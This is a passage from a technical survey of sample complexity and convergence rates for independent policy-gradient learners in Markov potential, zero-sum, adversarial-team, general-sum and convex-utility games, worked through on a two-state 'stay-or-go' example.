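With a simulator that can start play from any state and action, the variance no longer contains 1/α, so M is of order ε^−2 and the total is of order ε^−4. Barakat and colleagues prove both totals, ε^−4 with a simulator and ε^−5 without one. The simulator method needs a separate batch for each combination of player, state and that player's action, which means eight batches per update in stay-or-go. The order notation for the ε^−4 total omits this factor.

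### Costs of variance and costs of the proof

The factor 1/α reflects real noise in the gradient estimates. With α = 0.01, each player near the good equilibrium of the stay-or-go game chooses "go" with probability 0.995. Suppose that player 1 stays on the first step and both players go on the second. The REINFORCE estimate for "stay" is then 1,620, and one update with step size 1/7,200 raises player 1's probability of staying from 0.005 to about 0.12.

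Players who keep exploring also need α to be of order ε. In stay-or-go, exploration leaves a gap of about 0.45α. The general bound of α/(1−γ)² gives 100α, so its constant is loose, but its linear dependence on α is correct.

Other methods give the same exponent. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, the players estimate Q-values instead of gradients. Each player records one state, action and sampled return per trajectory, and fits its Q-values to K of these records by linear regression, where K now counts trajectories. The regression error falls like 1/K, and with exploration at rate α it leads to a gap of order α + √(1/(αK)). The best α is of order K^(−1/3), so a gap of ε again needs ε^−3 trajectories per update. Etesami also cites a method by Dong and co-authors whose total Nash regret (the sum of the gaps over all T rounds) is of order T^(4/5). The average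 gap is therefore of order T^(−1/5), which again corresponds to ε^−5.

The constants owe much more to the proofs. Putting the REINFORCE variance bound into the count gives a total proportional to

D⁴ · S² · n² · A³ · ΔΦ / ((1−γ)^10 · ε^5).

One of the ten powers of 1/(1−γ) comes from the REINFORCE bound for direct parameterisation and is avoidable. Others come from worst-case curvature, which does not occur on the path to equilibrium in stay-or-go.

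This total contains the fourth power of the mismatch coefficient, partly because the ordinary gradient is small in rarely visited states. The update in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* uses Q-values without the factor λ(x), which speeds up learning in those states. The paper proves two bounds on the number of updates with exact values, each for a different step size. The first is of order ε^−2 and contains the fourth power of a mismatch coefficient. The second contains only the square of a smaller coefficient but is of order ε^−4. When all players have the same rewards, a single step size achieves ε^−2 with only the first power of the smaller coefficient, which suggests that the trade-off comes from the proof.

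Simultaneous learning may also require more samples. If the players take turns, one of them can learn a best reply while the others keep their policies fixed. As long as the gap exceeds ε, some player can raise its value, and hence Φ, by at least about ε/2, so there are at most order 1/ε turns. Each turn is a single-agent learning problem that needs order ε^−2 samples, for a total of order ε^−3. Jordan and colleagues report this rate for a turn-taking method by Song and co-authors. Current methods for learning without this coordination need two more powers of 1/ε. Nobody in this literature appears to have proved that independent learners cannot do better.

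### Learning from one continuing trajectory

The ε^−5 count assumes that play can restart from the starting distribution. Many systems, such as a data centre or a road network, never restart. Without restarts, the game may visit some states much less often than others, and if players update during play, the data come from a mixture of policies.

Cheng and colleagues remove the restarts but keep the policies fixed while collecting data. They study the undiscounted average reward per step. In each update, the players first run the game until the starting state has little effect, and use part of this period to estimate the average reward. They then divide the rest of the play into short windows. In each window, player i subtracts the estimated average from each of its rewards, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the score of its first action. The windows need only logarithmic length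 because the influence of the past fades exponentially.

Their count has the same structure as the discounted one. T is of order ε^−2, α is of order ε, and each update needs order ε^−3 windows, for a total of order ε^−5 time steps. The result relies on the strong assumption that, under every joint policy, the game can get from any state to any other. Stay-or-go violates this because the game never leaves g, and players who always stay never leave s. The full bound also contains S^7, A^5 and the ninth power of a coefficient that measures how slowly the effect of past states fades. With ten states, S^7 alone is ten million. Part of the dependence on S comes from the proof, which adds factors of S to the smoothness constant when it converts between two ways of measuring distance.

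Etesami studies discounted games that are only approximately potential games. In the first of two algorithms, the players keep their policies fixed until the game has visited every state L times, and then all update. The least-visited state therefore determines how long each round lasts. If the game spends 1% of its time in some state, collecting L samples there takes about 100L steps, most of which give more data than needed about other states.

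The average Nash gap falls like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Each round needs about √T samples per state, so T rounds take order T^(3/2) time steps. The gap after N time steps is therefore of order N^(−1/6), and reaching a gap of ε takes order ε^−6 time steps. The constant in this rate grows without limit as the game approaches an exact potential game and the bias in the players' feedback approaches zero. Etesami gives another choice of parameters that avoids this, but the gap then falls like T^(−1/6) after T rounds, or N^(−1/9) after N time steps.

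The second algorithm has no frozen periods. At every time step, each player:

1. draws an action from its current policy for the current state;
2. uses the one number it receives to form a noisy estimate of each action's advantage there;
3. blends this estimate into a running average stored for that state;
4. multiplies the action probabilities by factors that favour better actions, subject to a minimum probability.

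The policy in every other state stays the same until the game next goes there. Meanwhile, policy changes elsewhere can make the stored average outdated by changing the value of future play. The proof has to limit how old these averages become, so Etesami assumes that, from any state, exploring players reach every other state within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability. The average gap then falls like T^(−2/15), where T now counts time steps, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of ε^−7.5 steps. An earlier method by Maheshwari and co-authors also learns from a continuing trajectory, but it guarantees only that the players eventually converge, without a rate.

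Neither of Etesami's bounds contains a mismatch coefficient. Gradient domination handles the difference between λ′ and λ by bounding their ratio, which can be enormous. Etesami instead bounds the difference itself, through the largest effect δ that one player's action can have on the probabilities of the next state. This replaces a factor D by an added term of order

d(1+d)/(1−γ), where d = γδ/(1−γ).

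The term does not shrink with more data. In stay-or-go, δ is 1 because player 1's choice decides the next state whenever player 2 goes. Then d is 9 and the term is 900, while no Nash gap can exceed 10. At γ = 0.9, the term is below 10 only if δ is below about 0.07. So the result is useful for games with many players who each have little influence, such as users choosing among shared machines, which is Etesami's application.

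Small influence also makes the feedback easier to obtain. The algorithms assume that each player receives a bounded signal whose average is close to the true advantage of its action. If a player estimates this advantage from its immediate cost alone, the estimate omits the action's effect on future costs, but that effect is at most d.

Deviations from an exact potential game add another fixed term, proportional to the sixth root of the largest deviation, so a deviation of one millionth contributes 0.1 times a constant that grows with the number of players. For games whose potential is the discounted sum of a function of states and actions, Etesami replaces the sixth root with a term linear in the deviation.

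### Comparing the published rates

The table lists the main totals for players who update simultaneously. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* gives the first two totals in its comparison with earlier work.

| Source | Game | Feedback | Total for a gap of ε | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Potential | Own trajectories | ε^−6 | Samples |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | Potential | Samples for an estimated model | ε^−6 | Samples |
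| *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* | Potential, Q-values linear in known features | Own trajectories | ε^−5 | Trajectories of random length |
| Barakat and colleagues | Potential, general objectives | Simulator | ε^−4 | Steps |
| Barakat and colleagues | Potential, general objectives | Own trajectories | ε^−5 | Steps |
| Cheng and colleagues | Potential, average reward | One trajectory, policies fixed during each batch | ε^−5 | Steps |
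| Etesami | Nearly potential | One trajectory, policies fixed during each round | ε^−6, down to a floor | Steps |
| Etesami | Nearly potential | One trajectory, update at every step | ε^−7.5, down to a floor | Steps |

Counting steps instead of trajectories changes a total by roughly a factor of the effective horizon but does not change the exponent of ε. Confusing updates with samples is more serious. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) lists ε^−6 and ε^−5 as iteration counts, but they are sample counts. With exact gradients, both methods need only order ε^−2 iterations.

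For learners without a simulator, the improvement from ε^−6 to ε^−5 came from changes to the update and its analysis, since both results use the same kind of data. Leonardos and colleagues analyse a smoothed version of the potential, while Barakat and colleagues analyse the potential directly and average a batch of trajectories at each update. Cheng and colleagues argue that the sample bound in the earlier proof applies to a policy projected from the true gradient, which the players do not have, rather than from their estimate of it. Jordan and colleagues report that Mao and co-authors improved the rate further, to ε^−4.5, by reducing the variance of the gradient estimates.

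Constraints make the problem harder. Jordan and colleagues study games where players share a limit on a common cost, such as total pollution. The best policy for the potential within the limit is still an equilibrium, but the usual method of replacing the limit with a weighted penalty on the cost can fail with several players. Their players instead solve a sequence of easier problems, each with a penalty for moving far from the current policy. Within each problem, they use sampled gradients to reduce the cost when it is too high and to improve the potential otherwise. The number of samples is polynomial in the problem parameters, and players do not need to take turns. An earlier method by Alatur and co-authors, in which players take turns updating their policies, needs on the order of ε^−5 samples.

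None of the sampled rates in the last six rows guarantees that the players' final policy is good. They bound the average gap over all updates, or the average squared gap for Cheng and colleagues. So at least one update produced a policy with gap at most ε, but the players do not know which one. To find it, each player would have to estimate how much it could gain at many updates, which takes further play. Barakat and colleagues state their simulator-free result for an update picked at random. The expected gap at that update is at most ε, so the gap is at most 2ε with probability at least one half. Independent players would have to pick the same random update, for example by sharing a random seed in advance.

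The average policy need not be near an equilibrium even when the average gap is small, as Sahitaj and colleagues note for games whose rewards and transitions respond to the players' policies. The same can happen in ordinary potential games. In stay-or-go, the average of the two equilibria is p = q = 0.5, where either player could gain 1.26 by deviating.

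## Convergence in zero-sum and general-sum games

In a Markov potential game, a small update raises the potential by an amount proportional to the step size η, while noise lowers it by an amount proportional to η², so small enough steps make progress despite the noise. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have no shared function that their updates increase. Noise can push both of them away from an equilibrium, and their updates often do not bring them back.

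### Why equal step sizes fail

Take matching pennies, played for a single step. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 2 receives 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and player 1 receives the opposite. If player 1 shows heads with probability ½ + u and player 2 with probability ½ + w, player 2's expected reward is V = 4uw. The only equilibrium is u = w = 0. Player 1 wants to lower V and player 2 wants to raise it, so their exact gradient steps are

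u ← u − 4ηw and w ← w + 4ηu.

Each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + w², by 1 + 16η². The players' policies spiral outwards until they reach the edge of the policy set, and then keep circling.

With η = 0.01 and exact gradients, players who start at distance 0.01 from the equilibrium need about 4,200 updates to drift out to 0.28. With REINFORCE they need about 100, even if they start exactly at the equilibrium. The noise adds at least 8η² to the expected squared distance at every update, and the exact part of the step has no first-order pull toward the equilibrium to offset it. A smaller step size only delays the drift, which takes 10,000 updates instead of 100 at η = 0.001.

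Averaging the policies over all updates solves the problem in matching pennies because V is linear in each player's policy. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this argument fails in Markov games, where the value is not linear in the policy. They also cite Anne Condon's result that, in games where only one player moves in each state, two players who improve their policies independently can cycle forever, even with exact Q-values. The players converge if one improves gradually while the other always plays a best reply.

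### The two-timescale theorem

Daskalakis and colleagues imitate that arrangement with ordinary gradient steps by giving one player a much larger step size. In matching pennies, if player 1 uses step size η_x and player 2 uses a larger η_y, the cycle flattens into an ellipse on which u never exceeds ½√(η_x/η_y). With a ratio of 1 to 100, player 1 stays within 0.05 of the equilibrium, and no opponent can win more than 0.1 from it on average. Player 2 still swings between always heads and always tails, so only the slow player ends up with a good policy.

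The theorem covers any two-player zero-sum Markov game with random stopping. Both players use REINFORCE with α-greedy exploration and update after every episode. Write W(x) for the most that player 2 could get against player 1's policy x. For a target accuracy ε, the theorem requires

- a slow step size η_x of order ε^10.5 and a fast step size η_y of order ε^6;
- exploration rates α_x of order ε for the slow player and α_y of order ε² for the fast one.

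After a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, the average of W(x) over all updates exceeds the lowest possible W by at most ε in expectation. In the full version, Daskalakis and colleagues give the number of episodes as order

A^10.75 · S^1.25 · C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 · (1−γ)^48.5),

where A is the larger player's number of actions and C is a mismatch coefficient. This C is smaller than the coefficient for potential games, because it compares state visits only for pairs of policies in which one player plays a best reply. The exponents are still enormous. At ε = 0.1 the factor for accuracy alone is about 3 trillion, and at γ = 0.9 the factor for the horizon is above 10^48. The paper makes no attempt to optimise them.

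The guarantee applies to individual policies, so a policy picked at random from the sequence has expected error at most ε. With equal step sizes, the policies can cycle, and every policy in the cycle can be bad. To also get a good policy for player 2, the players run the procedure again with the roles swapped. In a zero-sum game, two policies that are each within ε of optimal together have a Nash gap of at most 2ε.

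### How the fast player's noise reaches the slow player

The slow player's REINFORCE estimate is unbiased for the gradient against the fast player's current policy, but the slow player needs the gradient against a best reply to lower W. The difference between these gradients acts as a bias, and its size depends on how much the fast player could still gain by switching to a best reply.

The proof tracks two quantities. Let σ_x and σ_y be the standard deviations of the two players' gradient estimates, and leave out constants that depend on the game. Over T updates,

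average shortfall ≤ √(1/(η_y T)) + √(η_x σ_x/η_y) + √(η_y σ_y²) + α_y

average squared gradient of W ≤ 1/(η_x T) + average shortfall + η_x σ_x².

The first line covers the fast player's starting error, the movement of its target as the slow player changes, its own noise, and its exploration. The square roots appear because the analysis bounds the fast player's average squared gradient, while gradient domination bounds its shortfall in terms of the gradient's length. For the second line, the proof uses a smoothed version of W, called a Moreau envelope, because W need not have a gradient everywhere. In matching pennies, for example, W is 2|u|, which has a kink at the equilibrium.

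For an error of ε, the squared gradient must be of order ε², so every term in the shortfall must be too. This means that η_y σ_y² must be of order ε⁴ because of the fast player's noise, and η_x σ_x/η_y must be of order ε⁴ because of the moving target. The number of updates must be of order 1/(ε² η_x). With bounded noise, these conditions give the middle column of the table.

| | Bounded noise | REINFORCE with exploration |
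|---|---|---|
| Fast step size | ε^4 | ε^6 |
| Slow step size | ε^8 | ε^10.5 |
| Episodes | ε^−10 | ε^−12.5 |

The last column results from exploration. The fast player's exploration bias enters the squared gradient directly, so α_y must be of order ε², which makes that player's variance σ_y² of order ε^−2. The slow player's α_x only needs to be of order ε, which makes σ_x of order ε^−0.5. Multiplying these into the step sizes gives the theorem's exponents.

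The slow player's error thus grows with the fourth root of η_y σ_y². To halve that part of the error, the fast player must cut its step size by a factor of 16, and the slow player must cut its own by an even larger factor. In matching pennies with exact gradients, a step-size ratio of order ε² is enough, whereas the theorem uses ε^4.5, so part of the slowdown probably comes from the proof.

### Convergence of the last policy

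Players who learn while they play care about their final policy rather than a randomly chosen earlier one. With exact gradients, the extragradient method often makes the final policies converge to an equilibrium even when the players use equal step sizes. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update from the original point. In matching pennies, each update with step size η multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴, so the players spiral inwards when η < 1/4.

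The method loses this advantage when gradients are noisy. Each update reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by 16η² times its current value, while noise adds about 8η². These effects balance at a squared distance of 0.5, which is as far away as the corners of the policy set. If players average M runs for each gradient, the squared distance settles near 0.5/M, whatever their step size. To stay within 0.05 of the equilibrium, they need about 200 runs per gradient.

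Even with exact gradients, the standard convergence proof fails for Markov games. It requires the Minty variational inequality, which says that the joint update direction never points away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues construct a game that violates this condition, with one state and two actions per player, in which player 1's action affects the probability that play stops. The extragradient method still converged in their experiments on this game and on randomly generated games with several states. In 2020, they left a proof of its convergence as an open problem.

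Later work obtained last-iterate guarantees with other methods. In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors proved one for a symmetric method in which each player runs an optimistic gradient method in every state, while a critic slowly learns the states' values. In 2023 Yang Cai and co-authors gave convergence rates for players who see only their own rewards and need no synchronisation. Their method adds an entropy term that favours random play, which supplies the missing inward pull. After t steps, the gap falls like t^(−1/8) in games with one state, and almost like t^(−1/9) in Markov games where play can get from any state to any other under all policies. For other Markov games they prove only a weaker form of convergence.

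### A team against one adversary

In an adversarial team game, several players share a reward and one adversary receives its negative. The game is an ordinary zero-sum game if the team has one member, and a game of identical interests if the adversary has only one action. Kalogiannis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns an approximate Nash equilibrium of an adversarial team game from sampled play.

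The difficulty is that a good policy for the team does not determine a good policy for the adversary. In matching pennies, if player 1 plays u = 0, every policy of player 2 is a best reply, but only w = 0 completes the equilibrium. An earlier algorithm found the right reply by solving a linear program, which requires full knowledge of the game. The learning algorithm instead subtracts a penalty from the adversary's value,

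V − (ν/2) · ‖λ‖²,

where λ is the adversary's state-action occupancy and ν is a small positive number. The penalty makes the best reply unique. In matching pennies it equals w = 2u/ν when u is small, so at u = 0 the adversary plays exactly w = 0.

The penalty also gives the team a smooth function to descend. Against the unique reply, player 1's step becomes u ← u(1 − 8η/ν), which shrinks u at every update. With REINFORCE noise and an exact reply, the squared distance settles near ην/4, so a smaller step size now reduces the error. But the penalty biases the adversary's objective by at most ν/(2(1−γ)²), or 50ν at γ = 0.9.

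The algorithm has two nested loops:

1. The team keeps its policies fixed. The adversary repeatedly samples a batch of trajectories of length H and estimates its occupancy with the truncated weighted count.
2. The adversary subtracts ν times this estimate from its rewards, computes a reward-to-go gradient with the adjusted rewards, and updates its policy. It continues until it is close to its best reply.
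3. Each team member averages a batch of REINFORCE estimates from its own record and takes one gradient step.

The penalty weight ν must be small because the team's gradients omit the penalty. Truncating play affects the adversary's estimates, but the team's REINFORCE estimates do not need it if play stops at random.

The number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game and a mismatch coefficient, and it depends on the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product. The exponents are again large. The adversary's feasible occupancies change with the team's policy, so the gradients of the team's objective at two policies can differ by an amount proportional to the square root of the distance between the policies. For gradients of that type, the number of updates rises from order ε^−2 to order ε^−3. For a wider class of problems with the same structure, Kalogiannis and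 colleagues count order 1/(ν²ε³) outer updates, each with about 1/(ν³ε²) inner updates. If ν is of order ε, the total is of order ε^−10 inner updates, not counting the trajectories in each batch.

The team and the adversary must also take turns, which requires more coordination than using two step sizes. Kalogiannis and colleagues leave open whether a two-timescale method could replace the inner loop.

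### Players with independent states

The adversary's feasible occupancies stop moving if no player affects another player's state. Consider households that each manage a battery. A household's charge depends only on its own actions, but the price it pays depends on everyone's. Each player's long-run state frequencies then depend only on its own policy. If every player's process settles to such frequencies, the joint frequency of states and actions is the product of the individual ones. Player i's long-run average reward is therefore

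V_i = Σ over joint states x and actions a of λ_1(x_1, a_1) · … · λ_n(x_n, a_n) · r_i(x, a),

where λ_j is player j's long-run frequency of each state and action, which sums to one. This value is linear in λ_i. The formula depends on averaging over time. With discounting, the other players' state probabilities change from step to step, and a discounted sum of products is not a product of discounted sums.

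Each player can now update its occupancy instead of its policy. The gradient entry for a state and action is the average reward the player receives there, so the player needs no scores and no sums over the rest of a trajectory. Mirror descent chooses

new λ_i = the valid λ that maximises η⟨ĝ_i, λ⟩ − KL(λ, λ_i),

where ĝ_i is the estimated gradient and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far λ is from the current λ_i. An occupancy is valid if it sums to one and play enters each state as often as it leaves it. To check this, the player must know or learn its own transition probabilities. It then plays each action with probability λ_i(x, a) divided by the total for state x.

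Because the value is linear in player i's occupancy λ_i, the gain from a best reply equals the first-order gain exactly, and no mismatch coefficient appears. Two opposed players with equal step sizes can still cycle, but averaging again works if they average occupancies rather than policies. For unbiased estimates with variance σ², the gap of the average after T updates is of order 1/(ηT) + ησ², so with a suitable step size η, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² updates. If a player samples one visit, divides its reward by λ_i(x, a), and keeps every frequency at least of order ε, its estimate has variance of order 1/ε, and the total is of order ε^−3 updates. Waiting for the players' states to settle after each policy change adds more steps.

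This argument requires the players' interests to be opposed. One-shot games are the special case in which every player has a single state, so finding an equilibrium with general rewards is still at least as hard as in one-shot games. Etesami's earlier work on games with independent state processes uses mirror descent and dual averaging, a related method. It gives polynomial bounds under extra conditions on the rewards, such as social concavity, which two-player zero-sum games of this form satisfy.

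### General-sum games: conditions on step size, bias and noise

Without any restriction on the rewards, results for gradient play describe what happens near a particular equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues study an equilibrium π* that is stable, meaning that for every other joint policy π close to it,

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0,

where v(π) contains all the players' gradients. The players' joint step then has a component towards π*. In matching pennies, the left-hand side is exactly zero everywhere, so its equilibrium is not stable.

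Let the step size at update k be of order k^−p, with p at most 1. Let the bias be at most of order k^−b, and the standard deviation of the noise at most of order k^c. If the players start close enough to π* and the step sizes are small enough, they converge to π* with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that

p + b > 1 and p − c > ½.

The conditions come from tracking the squared distance to π*. At each update, the bias adds at most a constant times k^−p · k^−b, and the noise adds on average a constant times k^−2p · k^2c. The sum of k^−s over all k is finite exactly when s > 1, so the conditions p + b > 1 and 2p − 2c > 1 keep the total contribution of bias and noise finite. When p is at most 1, the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the policies can still move as far as they need to.

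For REINFORCE with an exploration rate of order k^−r, the bias is of order k^−r and the standard deviation is of order k^(r/2). The conditions become 1 − p < r < 2p − 1, and such an r exists only if p > 2/3.

### How fast the distance shrinks

A convergence rate requires a minimum pull towards π*. Giannou and colleagues assume that π* is second-order stationary, which gives

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ ≤ −μ‖π − π*‖²

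near π*, for some μ > 0. Let d_k be the expected squared distance at update k, on the event that the players stay near π*, and let the step size be η/k^p. Then

d_(k+1) ≤ (1 − 2μη/k^p) · d_k + C₁ k^(−p−b) + C₂ k^(−2p+2c).

The distance settles where the pull balances the two error terms. Dividing the error terms by k^−p shows that d_k is of order k^−q, where q is the smaller of b and p − 2c. With unbiased gradients and bounded noise, b can be arbitrarily large and c is 0, so p = 1 gives d_k of order 1/k. With REINFORCE, q is the smaller of r and p − r, which is largest at r = p/2, so p = 1 gives d_k of order 1/√k. The players then come within distance ε after order ε^−4 episodes.

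When p = 1, these rates require 2μη to exceed q, and players do not know μ in advance. If 2μη does not exceed q, d_k falls only like k^(−2μη). If 2μη is 0.1, reducing d_k a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as many updates. With exact gradients, a constant step size gives exponentially fast convergence.

The 1/√k rate can probably be improved, because the proof multiplies the bias by the largest distance between any two joint policies, while the bias's actual effect is proportional to the current distance from π*. If the proof uses the current distance instead, the bias enters the bound squared, and q becomes the smaller of 2r and 1 − r. With r = 1/3, d_k is of order k^(−2/3), and ε^−3 episodes are enough. This matches the best trade-off between exploration bias and variance for a single gradient estimate.

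Stability is also restrictive, because every stable equilibrium is deterministic, with a strict preference in every state. Suppose that at π* a player randomises between two actions in some state that play visits. Both actions must be optimal, so the player's value does not change as the player moves between mixtures of them. In that direction ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ is zero, so π* is not stable. The same holds if an unused action ties with the one the player takes. Giannou and colleagues treat second-order stationary equilibria as a broader class, but note that a concrete non-strict example is not easy to construct.

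### Reaching a deterministic equilibrium in finite time

Near a strict equilibrium, the gradient entry for each player's equilibrium action exceeds those for its other actions by at least some c₀ > 0. Ordinary projected updates can reach the equilibrium exactly, but one large REINFORCE estimate can then move the policies away from it. Giannou and colleagues avoid this with lazy projection, in which each player keeps an unprojected running total of its gradient steps and plays the projection of that total.

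In each state, the equilibrium action's total builds up a lead over the others. The lead grows by at least c₀ times the step size at each update, apart from accumulated errors, which stay bounded with high probability under the same conditions on p, b and c. Once the lead reaches 1, the projection gives the equilibrium action probability 1. Later bad estimates only reduce the lead. The players' policies then equal π* from some finite update onwards, although players who explore still sample from the α-greedy versions.

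The time depends strongly on the step-size exponent p. In stay-or-go, when both players always go, each update increases the lead of "go" over "stay" by 0.9 times the step size. At this rate, building a lead of 1 from zero takes about 130,000 updates with step sizes 0.01/k^0.7, but about 10^48 with 0.01/k, because the sum of 1/k grows only logarithmically.

### Why the guarantee is only local

A game can have several equilibria, and gradient play can also settle into cycles, so the outcome depends on the starting point. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at γ = 0.9 has two strict equilibria, cooperation and permanent defection, if some runs start in the spoiled state. Cooperation is the better choice only while the other player cooperates with probability above 0.68. Players who start with a cooperation probability of 0.95 usually move to full cooperation, but a few unlucky gradient estimates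 can push both below the threshold, after which their updates lead to defection. Smaller steps reduce the chance of this but don't eliminate it.

However, the result applies to the policies that players use at each update, while the rates for potential games apply to an average over updates. Giannou and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Players would use a constant step size for the first part of their episodes, which can bring them near an equilibrium in a potential game, and then switch to steps of order 1/k to converge to it.

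## Objectives that are not sums of rewards

A player may want to visit all states evenly, imitate an expert, or share a resource fairly. Steps have no fixed reward under such goals, because the value of one more visit to a state depends on how often play already goes there. A policy gradient still exists, and a player can estimate it from sampled play, but the usual estimate is biased and longer runs do not remove the bias.

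### Utilities of the occupancy measure

Let d(x) be the share of state x in the discounted state distribution. An ordinary value is linear in these shares. In a convex Markov game, a model that Ian Gemp and co-authors introduced, player i instead has a utility F_i that is a concave function of its own state-action occupancy and may also depend on the other players' policies. Concave means that the average of two occupancies is worth at least as much as their utilities on average. In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat and colleagues define the larger class of general-utility Markov games, where F_i may depend on every player's occupancy. Typical utilities are:

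- **Exploration:** the entropy −Σ d(x) ln d(x), which is highest when play divides its time evenly between the states.
- **Imitation:** minus the relative entropy between the player's occupancy and an expert's.
- **Team coverage:** minus the relative entropy between the players' average occupancy and a target, for example for robots that patrol an area.
- **Fairness:** a concave function of several expected returns, such as the sum of their logarithms. Each return is linear in the occupancy, so the whole is concave in it.

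The theory of Barakat and colleagues requires F_i to be jointly concave in all the occupancies, which rules out a product of two players' occupancies.

Suppose the players of stay-or-go ignore the reward in g and both want the entropy of the state distribution to be high. At p = q = 0.5, the distribution puts 0.308 on s and 0.692 on g, and its entropy is 0.617. The maximum is ln 2 = 0.693, which the players reach whenever pq = 1/9, for example at p = q = 1/3. If player 2 keeps q = 0.5, player 1's best reply is p = 0.22. Always staying would give an entropy of 0, and always going would give 0.474. With ordinary rewards a player always has a deterministic best reply, but here player 1 has to randomise.

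### The derivative of the utility acts as a reward

By the chain rule, player i's gradient is

∇_i F(d) = Σ over x of r̄(x) · ∇_i d(x), where r̄(x) = ∂F/∂d(x) at the current d.

The share d(x) is 1−γ times the value of a game whose reward is 1 in state x and 0 elsewhere, so ∇_i d(x) is 1−γ times an ordinary policy gradient. Adding the terms gives 1−γ times the policy gradient of a game whose reward in state x is r̄(x). Researchers call r̄ the pseudo-reward. It depends on the current policies, but the player treats it as fixed while computing the gradient.

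For the entropy, the pseudo-reward is r̄(x) = −ln d(x) − 1, which is higher in rarely visited states. In stay-or-go, it is 0.18 in s and −0.63 in g, a difference of ln(0.692/0.308) = 0.811. Raising p increases the share of g by 0.426 per unit of p, which is the earlier gradient, 4.26, multiplied by 1−γ. Player 1's gradient is therefore −0.811 × 0.426 = −0.345, so it should go less often to increase the entropy.

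If a player's utility depends on several players' occupancies, the player's pseudo-reward is a sum of derivatives, one for each of those occupancies, so the player needs to know them. In the algorithm of Barakat and colleagues, all players send one another their occupancy estimates before every update. They don't need to do this if each player's utility depends only on that player's own occupancy.

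Concavity also carries gradient domination over to these games. If player i changes its policy so that the distribution moves from d to d′, then

F(d′) − F(d) ≤ Σ over x of r̄(x) · [d′(x) − d(x)].

The right-hand side is the gain in an ordinary game with fixed rewards r̄. The known inequality applies to that game, so the ε^−4 and ε^−5 totals for potential games also hold for these utilities. In stay-or-go, player 1's best reply raises the entropy by 0.076, which is less than the right-hand side of 0.156.

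Non-linear utilities can make learning more stable. With ordinary rewards, gradient updates do not move nearby policies towards an equilibrium in which players randomise. In the entropy game with q = 0.5, however, player 1's gradient is positive below p = 0.22 and negative above it, so its updates move p towards this randomised best reply.

### The plug-in estimator and its bias

A player doesn't know d, so it has to estimate the pseudo-reward too. The plug-in estimator does this in three steps:

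1. All players fix their policies and play M runs. Player i estimates d from them, for instance with the discount-weighted count.
2. Player i computes the derivative of its utility at this estimate.
3. Player i uses the result as the reward in an ordinary estimator such as reward-to-go.

Even if the estimate of d is unbiased, the derivative computed from it is generally biased, because the derivative at an average differs from the average of the derivatives unless the derivative is linear. A quadratic utility has a linear derivative, so the penalty (ν/2)‖λ‖² that stabilises a team against an adversary causes no such bias, provided that the player uses separate runs for steps 1 and 3.

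The entropy does cause a bias. If play in stay-or-go spends W steps in s, the run's estimates are 0.9^W for g and 1 − 0.9^W for s. The estimated difference between the pseudo-rewards is then ln(0.9^W/(1 − 0.9^W)), which is 2.20 when W = 1 and −0.62 when W = 10. Its average over W is 0.961, while the true difference is 0.811. With separate runs for the gradient, the gradient estimate averages −0.410, which is 19% too large in magnitude.

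For M runs, a second-order expansion gives

bias of the difference ≈ ½ · h″ · (variance of one run) / M = ½ × 8.48 × 0.0366 / M = 0.155/M,

where h″ is the second derivative of ln(d/(1−d)) at d = 0.692. The table shows the resulting averages.

| Runs used to estimate d | Average gradient estimate |
|---|---|
| Exact d | −0.345 |
| 1, separate from the gradient's runs | −0.410 |
| 10, separate | −0.352 |
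| 100, separate | −0.346 |
| 1, used again for a REINFORCE gradient | −0.169 |

Longer runs do not help, because these figures already assume endless runs. The first seven steps carry 52% of the discounted weight, so the start of a run largely determines its occupancy, and a million more steps cannot make that occupancy typical. Truncation bias, by contrast, shrinks as runs get longer, but sampling more runs does not reduce it.

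Cutting the runs short makes the problem worse for the entropy. With H = 20, about one run in 240 contains no visit to g, so the estimated share of g is zero and its pseudo-reward is infinite. Wolf and colleagues avoid this in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* by replacing ln d with ln(d + σ) in the entropy, where σ is a small constant proportional to the target accuracy.

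The scale of the occupancy estimate also matters. Barakat and colleagues define the occupancy with the factor 1−γ, but their printed estimator omits it. At γ = 0.9, the omission only subtracts 2.3 from the entropy pseudo-reward in every state, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But under an imitation utility of −Σ (d(x) − e(x))², where e is the expert's distribution, a player who already matches the expert would get a pseudo-reward of about −18e(x) instead of zero, and would learn to avoid the states the expert visits most.

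### How fast the bias falls

How quickly the bias shrinks with more runs depends on how smooth the utility is. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for a single learner who maximises a concave function of several returns. If we assume only that the derivative's rate of change is bounded, the error in the pseudo-reward is at most proportional to the error in the estimated returns, and the bias is at most of order 1/√M. If the derivative is itself smooth, it can be expanded around the true returns. The linear term averages to zero because the estimated returns are unbiased, and the remaining bias is of order 1/M, as in the entropy example.

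The slower rate occurs in practice, for instance with constraints. Suppose a learner incurs a penalty β · max(0, R)², where R is the amount by which its occupancy exceeds some limit. The derivative contains max(0, R), which has a kink at R = 0. A learner exactly at the limit should incur no penalty, but its estimate of R is above zero about half the time, so the estimated max(0, R) averages about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the estimate of R. If the limit in stay-or-go is a share of 0.308 for s, that average is 0.0076 with 100 runs, and four times as many runs only halve it. The learner will therefore be too cautious on average.

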